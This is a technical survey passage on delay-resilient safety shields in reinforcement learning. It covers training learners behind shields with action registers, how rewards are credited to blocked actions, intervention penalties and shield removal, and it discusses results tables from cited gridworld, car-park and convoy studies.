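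| δ | Permitted actions, all pairs | Permitted actions, winning pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 70% | 88% |
| 3 | 60% | 86% |

The middle column includes losing pairs, which a shielded robot never reaches, so the right-hand column better reflects the pairs it encounters. But the right-hand column still weights all winning pairs equally, including some the robot will rarely reach. Averaging over the pairs that occur in actual runs is better.

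Intervention counts are easier to collect, but they depend on the agent and the replacement rule. In the gridworld at δ = 0, shields that permitted the same actions intervened between 85 and 117 times.

An engineer can use a log of blocked actions to find the blocks caused by the delay. Once the late readings have arrived, the engineer can look up the true state at each block and check whether the undelayed shield would have permitted the action. In the earlier replay with δ = 2, the delayed shield blocked "forward" four times, and the undelayed shield would have permitted it in one of those cases. Neither experiment's results include a count of these unnecessary blocks, although a simulator records everything needed to compute it.

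For driving, the quality of the ride matters too. Another chapter of Cano Córdoba's thesis compares a probabilistic shield, without delay, with an automatic emergency brake in a simulated car park. Both systems faced the same 20 arrangements of pedestrians for 20 seconds each. These are the averages and standard deviations for some of the measures:

| Measure | Emergency brake | Shield |
|---|---|---|
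| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 ± 1.00 m | 4.07 ± 0.96 m |
| Distance to goal | 13.2 ± 4.9 m | 12.8 ± 5.2 m |
| Brake use (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Jerk | 1.00 ± 0.80 m/s³ | 0.65 ± 0.65 m/s³ |

The shield kept about the same distance from pedestrians while braking less and giving a smoother ride. But the standard deviations are large, and if the runs were independent samples, the difference in jerk would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Comparing the two systems arrangement by arrangement could give a clearer answer.

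A test of a delay-resilient shield should report the same measures at each delay δ, along with the number of runs and every physical contact, including slow ones. It needs two controls, one without a shield and one with an ordinary shield that receives the delayed observations. It should also count the steps in which the vehicle made a move that the model excludes, because any such step can void the safety guarantee, even if nothing goes wrong at the time.

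## Training a learner behind a delay-resilient shield

Neither the gridworld robot nor the CARLA driver learned behind its shield. In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan and colleagues shielded learned controllers, but these had been trained with no delay present and did not account for it. The grid controller came from tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state, and the car-following controller was pre-trained.

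The shield's safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller chooses actions, so it holds however the learner was trained. But the learner can adapt to delayed observations and blocked actions only if it encounters them during training.

### Three set-ups

| Set-up | What the controller learns | When the shield guarantees safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded only in use | The best action for each current state | In use, but not in training |
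| Shielded during training | An action for each newest reading, averaged over what it may have done since | In training and in use |
| Shielded during training, with the action register as input | The best permitted action for each pair of reading and register | In training and in use |

A controller that gets its shield only after training acts on old readings as if they were current. Suppose the robot from the earlier sections has learned to keep a gap of 3 by moving forward when the gap is larger, holding at 3 and backing off when it is smaller. It starts at a gap of 5 after holding still, and the obstacle never moves. With current readings, the robot stops at 3. With readings two steps old and no shield, it overshoots to 1 and then keeps swinging between 1 and 5. A delay-resilient shield that replaces blocked moves with "hold" stops the robot at 4, but the shield has to block a forward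 move from the controller at every step after that. A learner trained with both the delay and the shield could have learned to hold at 4 by itself.

### Why the newest reading is not enough

Standard learning algorithms assume that the environment is an MDP, in which the learner's input and next action determine the probabilities of what follows. Late readings break this assumption. With δ = 2 and a reading of 5, the robot's gap is now between 1 and 3 if it has gone forward twice, and between 5 and 7 if it has backed off twice. Going forward again may be fatal in the first case and is harmless in the second. A learner that sees only the 5 has to give "forward" a single value, averaged over its possible earlier actions, and that average shifts whenever its policy changes.

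Adding the register restores the assumption. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, write x for the pair of reading and register and b(s | x) for the probability that the current state is s. The expected reward of an action then depends only on x and the action:

R_δ(x, a) = Σ b(s | x) · R(s, a)

The best policy for this larger MDP is also the best for the delayed problem, a result credited to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003). If the learner and the shield use the same model, the states with b(s | x) > 0 are exactly the forward set. The learner averages over these states, while the shield has to keep the agent safe whichever one it is in.

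The register also affects whether learning is guaranteed to converge. Könighofer and colleagues note that algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge behind a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. The actions a delay-resilient shield allows depend on the register, so the combined MDP's states are pairs of a reading and a register. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a learner that sees only the readings.

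The drawback is a larger input. A learner that uses a table faces the same exponential growth with the delay as the shield, but a neural network's input grows only linearly. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner common in these tests, has 17 measurements and 6 motor commands, so a delay of 20 steps raises the input from 17 numbers to 137. The network still has to learn what all the combinations of measurements and commands mean.

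### Recent methods for constant and random delay

Lee, Kim and Han measured this performance loss on HalfCheetah. All the agents in this table build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and critic networks estimate their value. SAC scored 8,608 without delay.

| Agent | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
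| Register as input | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| BPQL, an earlier method with a simpler value function | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| Lee, Kim and Han's method | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

The register alone helps at a delay of 5 steps but is nearly useless at 20. The scores are averages over a million steps of training, so a slow learner gets a low score even if it ends up doing well.

The new method relies on many pairs amounting to the same situation. If motion is fully predictable, each pair determines the exact current state, so the learner can merge all pairs that lead to the same state and have no more inputs than there were states. In practice, the program reconstructs undelayed experience from its log, trains a second policy on it as if there were no delay, and pulls the delayed policy towards that one.

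At δ = 20, this method beat its rivals on all six tasks, but it depends on predictable motion. With δ = 10 and random errors of about 10% of the maximum motor command, it kept 65% of its HalfCheetah score and BPQL kept 75% of its own, leaving BPQL slightly ahead (about 3,200 to 2,960). A shield can't merge pairs as freely, because two pairs with the same forward set may permit different actions.

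López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, improve the actor's training without changing its input. By the end of an episode, later readings have revealed the true state at every step. The critics learn from those true states, while the actor still receives only delayed readings. The critics aren't needed after training, so the finished controller is no larger than before.

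They summarise performance over delays of 0 to 16 steps as a number from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.182 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| SAC with hindsight | 0.634 | 0.237 | 0.024 |
| SAC with the register | 0.813 | 0.187 | 0.023 |
| SAC with both | 0.859 | 0.406 | 0.024 |

The combination worked best on the first two tasks. Nothing helped on the inverted pendulum, which is odd because Lee, Kim and Han's agent with the register scored 932 on a version of that task with 10 steps of delay, compared with 964 without delay. The two teams used different training set-ups, so how much the register helps seems to depend a lot on training details.

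Both methods assume a constant delay. The simplest extension to random delays is to hold early messages until they are δ steps old, as Lee and colleagues did in their earlier work, and Lee, Kim and Han suggest combining the two. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) covers agents that can't know when their commands will arrive. The agent sends a table of actions with a row for each possible arrival time, much like the spare actions that Chen and colleagues use for lost messages. A shield would have to check every row, or sit at the receiving end and check each action just before the machine carries it out.

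None of these methods guarantees safety, although some learners have safety terms in their rewards. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) trains a robot arm to follow a remote one by predicting the remote arm's current position. *DCT-MARL* (2025) trains cars in a convoy on an extended state that allows for late messages, and its safety penalty is zero until a car is already too close.

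Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, sorts the field into five families and rates the safety guarantees of four (longer inputs, networks with memory, prediction, and training on varied delays) as "None". He rates those of the fifth, safe reinforcement learning, as "Strong". That rating is generous, because the family includes methods that limit only the expected total of violations, so any single run may still crash. For safety-critical systems, he recommends combining a delay-aware input with a safety filter, which is the set-up in the last row of the first table.

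### Pre-shield or post-shield

Where a pre-shield is possible, the program looks up ρ_δ for the current pair at each step and gives the learner a mask, a list of the forbidden actions. The machine then always carries out the action the learner chose, so it is clear which action to credit with the reward. In Q-learning, the program also has to apply the next pair's mask when it estimates future rewards, because otherwise the estimate may be based on an action the shield will never allow.

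The mask also contains some information about the register. With δ = 2 and a reading of 5, the shield permits all three moves if the stored actions sum to 0 or more, rules out "forward" if they sum to −1, and permits only "back off" if they sum to −2. A learner without the register can therefore act differently after the same reading, but only because the mask restricts its choice.

Continuous commands usually call for a post-shield, and so does a learner on a remote computer. In Narasimhan and colleagues' system, the shield runs on the robot, so a mask sent to the remote controller would arrive late. A remote learner that uses the register also can't tell right away whether the shield replaced the action it proposed. It could work out the replacements if it had a copy of the shield and knew the delay of each message, and if the replacement rule were fixed.

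### Which action gets the credit

When a post-shield replaces "forward" with "hold", the reward that follows results from "hold". Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting that reward to the action the shield chose. If it were credited to "forward" instead, Q-learning would assign "forward" the same value as "hold" in that situation, which is correct only while the shield is on.

Crediting "hold" also has a drawback. The value of "forward" then never changes, so if it started high, the learner may propose "forward" forever. The program can avoid this by picking the permitted action to which the learner assigns the highest value, which in effect turns the post-shield into a pre-shield.

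By contrast, policy-gradient methods such as PPO directly adjust the probability of each proposed action. They can pair the proposed action with the reward that followed, as long as the designer treats the shield as part of the environment.

The register must contain the executed action, whatever the learning algorithm does. In the earlier replay with δ = 2, the shield replaced "forward" with "hold" at step 1. If the register had recorded "forward", the shield would have computed a worst possible gap of 1 instead of 2 at step 2 and forced the robot to back off unnecessarily. In other games, the same mistake could make the shield allow a fatal action.

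### Matching late rewards to actions

Rewards can also be delayed. With δ = 2, the reward for the action at step 1 reaches the learner at step 4, just after it has acted at step 3. An algorithm that ignores the delay will credit this reward to the action at step 3.

The remedy is to log each decision with its time, the pair, the proposed action and the executed action, then complete the entry when the matching reward and state arrive. If delays are random, matching them requires timestamps. A learner with the register can still learn without the log, because the register still contains the action that earned the reward when the reward arrives. Learning is slower, however, because the learner has to connect actions to rewards across δ more steps.

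*DCT-MARL* replaces the unknown reward with its expected value, given the late observations and the actions taken since. Lee, Kim and Han use the same expectation and assume that each reward arrives together with its state. A reward that arrived before its state could reveal something about the current state. For instance, a reward for being close to the obstacle would let the learner infer the gap before the sensor reading arrived. The shield would remain correct, but it would be stricter than necessary given the available information.

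### Penalising interventions

A designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a post-shield changes an action. *CBF-RL* (2025) does this with a barrier filter, in a setting without delay. The penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and the safe command, up to a limit of 1, so that the policy learns the filter's behaviour without the penalty outweighing the task reward.

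Delay makes penalizing blocked actions riskier, because some of them would have been safe. In the earlier replay, one in four would have been, and a penalty discourages safe and unsafe actions equally. The learner also needs to see the register to predict what the shield will block. With δ = 2, a learner that sees only the reading and faces a heavy penalty may give up "forward" at every reading below 7, which is the crude fixed margin that the register was supposed to replace.

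If the learner has the register, a small penalty seems the safer choice. In simulation, where the true state is known, a designer could go further and penalise the learner only for blocks that an undelayed shield would also have made.

### Removing the shield

Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 episodes in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. They either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents kept performing well, especially after the gradual removal, probably because the shield had led them to the rare rewards early.

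Removing the shield after training is harder to justify when observations are delayed. A learner without the register can't tell apart situations that produce the same reading, so it depends on the shield to do so. In Chen and colleagues' junction game, no rule based only on the newest reading is safe, so such a learner would fail without the shield however long it had trained. A learner with the register has enough information, but if it trained behind a pre-shield, it has never tried a forbidden action. Its values for those actions are guesses, which can affect its choices once the mask is removed.

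Adding the shield only after training may give better results. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) found that an agent trained without a shield and given one afterwards did better than an agent shielded throughout, in a simulated convoy with no observation delay. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. But this kind of training includes crashes, so it belongs in a simulator, which can still include the delay.

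### Studies that combined a shield with delay

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) trained cars with a safety shield. Each car knows its own state immediately but receives its neighbours' data late, by radio. The learner, a version of PPO, picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change. A controller turns the manoeuvre into a command, and a barrier filter corrects the command if necessary. The filter uses wider margins around the neighbours to allow for old data. Smith and colleagues penalise interventions and store the learner's own action with the reward.

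These are the results from 50 simulated test episodes each:

| System | Delay in steps | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, trained with delay | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| Shield, trained with delay | 2 | 2 | 125 |
| Shield, trained with delay | 5 | 1 | 162 |
| Shield, trained with delay | varying, 0 to 5 | 0 | 140 |
| Shield, no delay modelling | 2 | 15 | 76 |
| No shield | 2 | 42 | 29 |

At a delay of 2, the drops from 42 collisions to 15 and from 15 to 2 are too large to be chance, so both the shield and the delay modelling appear to reduce collisions. The experiment can't show whether the second drop came from the learner's training or from the filter's wider margins. The system without delay modelling was also an earlier design that may differ in other ways.

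The collisions that happened with the shield on mean that its guarantee failed or didn't apply. One possible cause is the emergency stop that the system makes when the filter finds no safe command, as sometimes happens, because stopping isn't always safe on a highway. The returns are also puzzling, since a delay of 5 steps can't make driving easier than a delay of 1. Differences between training runs probably explain this, and could also explain the small differences in collisions between the shielded versions.

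Smith and colleagues then moved the trained policies to one-tenth-scale cars without further training. The shielded, delay-trained versions had no collisions on either of two tracks, while the version without a shield had one to three in each setting. The measured latency was 10 to 20 ms, but the cars sent data only five times a second, so the newest data could be about 220 ms old just before a new message arrived. That is more than two of the policy's 100 ms steps. Even late data were useful, since the filter intervened 11.4% of the time with communication and 18.7% without it.

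This is still quite different from a learner behind a delay-resilient shield as defined here. Only the neighbours' data were late, so the cars did not need an action register, and widening a margin is a cruder correction than computing ρ_δ.

*Physics Enhanced Residual Policy Learning (PERPL) for safety cruising in mixed traffic* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger of a shield that checks only the next step. In its simulations, a car follows another using data 0.3 s old and brakes that respond gradually, while such a shield, called a barrier, keeps the time gap between 1 and 3 seconds. No learner triggered the barrier on the training data. On harsher data, the barrier was active 7.92% of the time for a plain PPO driver, and never for one that learned corrections to a simple linear controller. In one run, the PPO driver braked too gently and the barrier then required a deceleration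 of 12.1 m/s², more than ordinary road tyres can deliver. A shield computed from the winning region of a model with realistic brakes would have intervened earlier.

### An experiment that would compare the set-ups

None of these studies compares the three set-ups behind a delay-resilient shield, though the tools for doing so exist. Pranger and Könighofer describe a wrapper that gives a standard PPO program the shield's mask at every training step, and an experimenter would only have to make it look up pairs instead of states. The treasure-collecting gridworld would suit the test because a shield can keep the robot safe there at delays up to 3. Storing three moves, each from a choice of 25, would add 75 numbers to the network's input.

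Four learners would be enough:

| Delay in training | Shield in training | Register as input |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

Every learner would take the final test with the same shield, then a second test without it. Training each learner 20 times at each delay of 1, 2 and 3 would take 240 runs. Comparing the last two rows would show how much the register helps a shielded learner. The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the learner trained with the shield. If they scored the same, an engineer with a good simulator could train without the shield and add it afterwards, and would need it during training only on a real machine.
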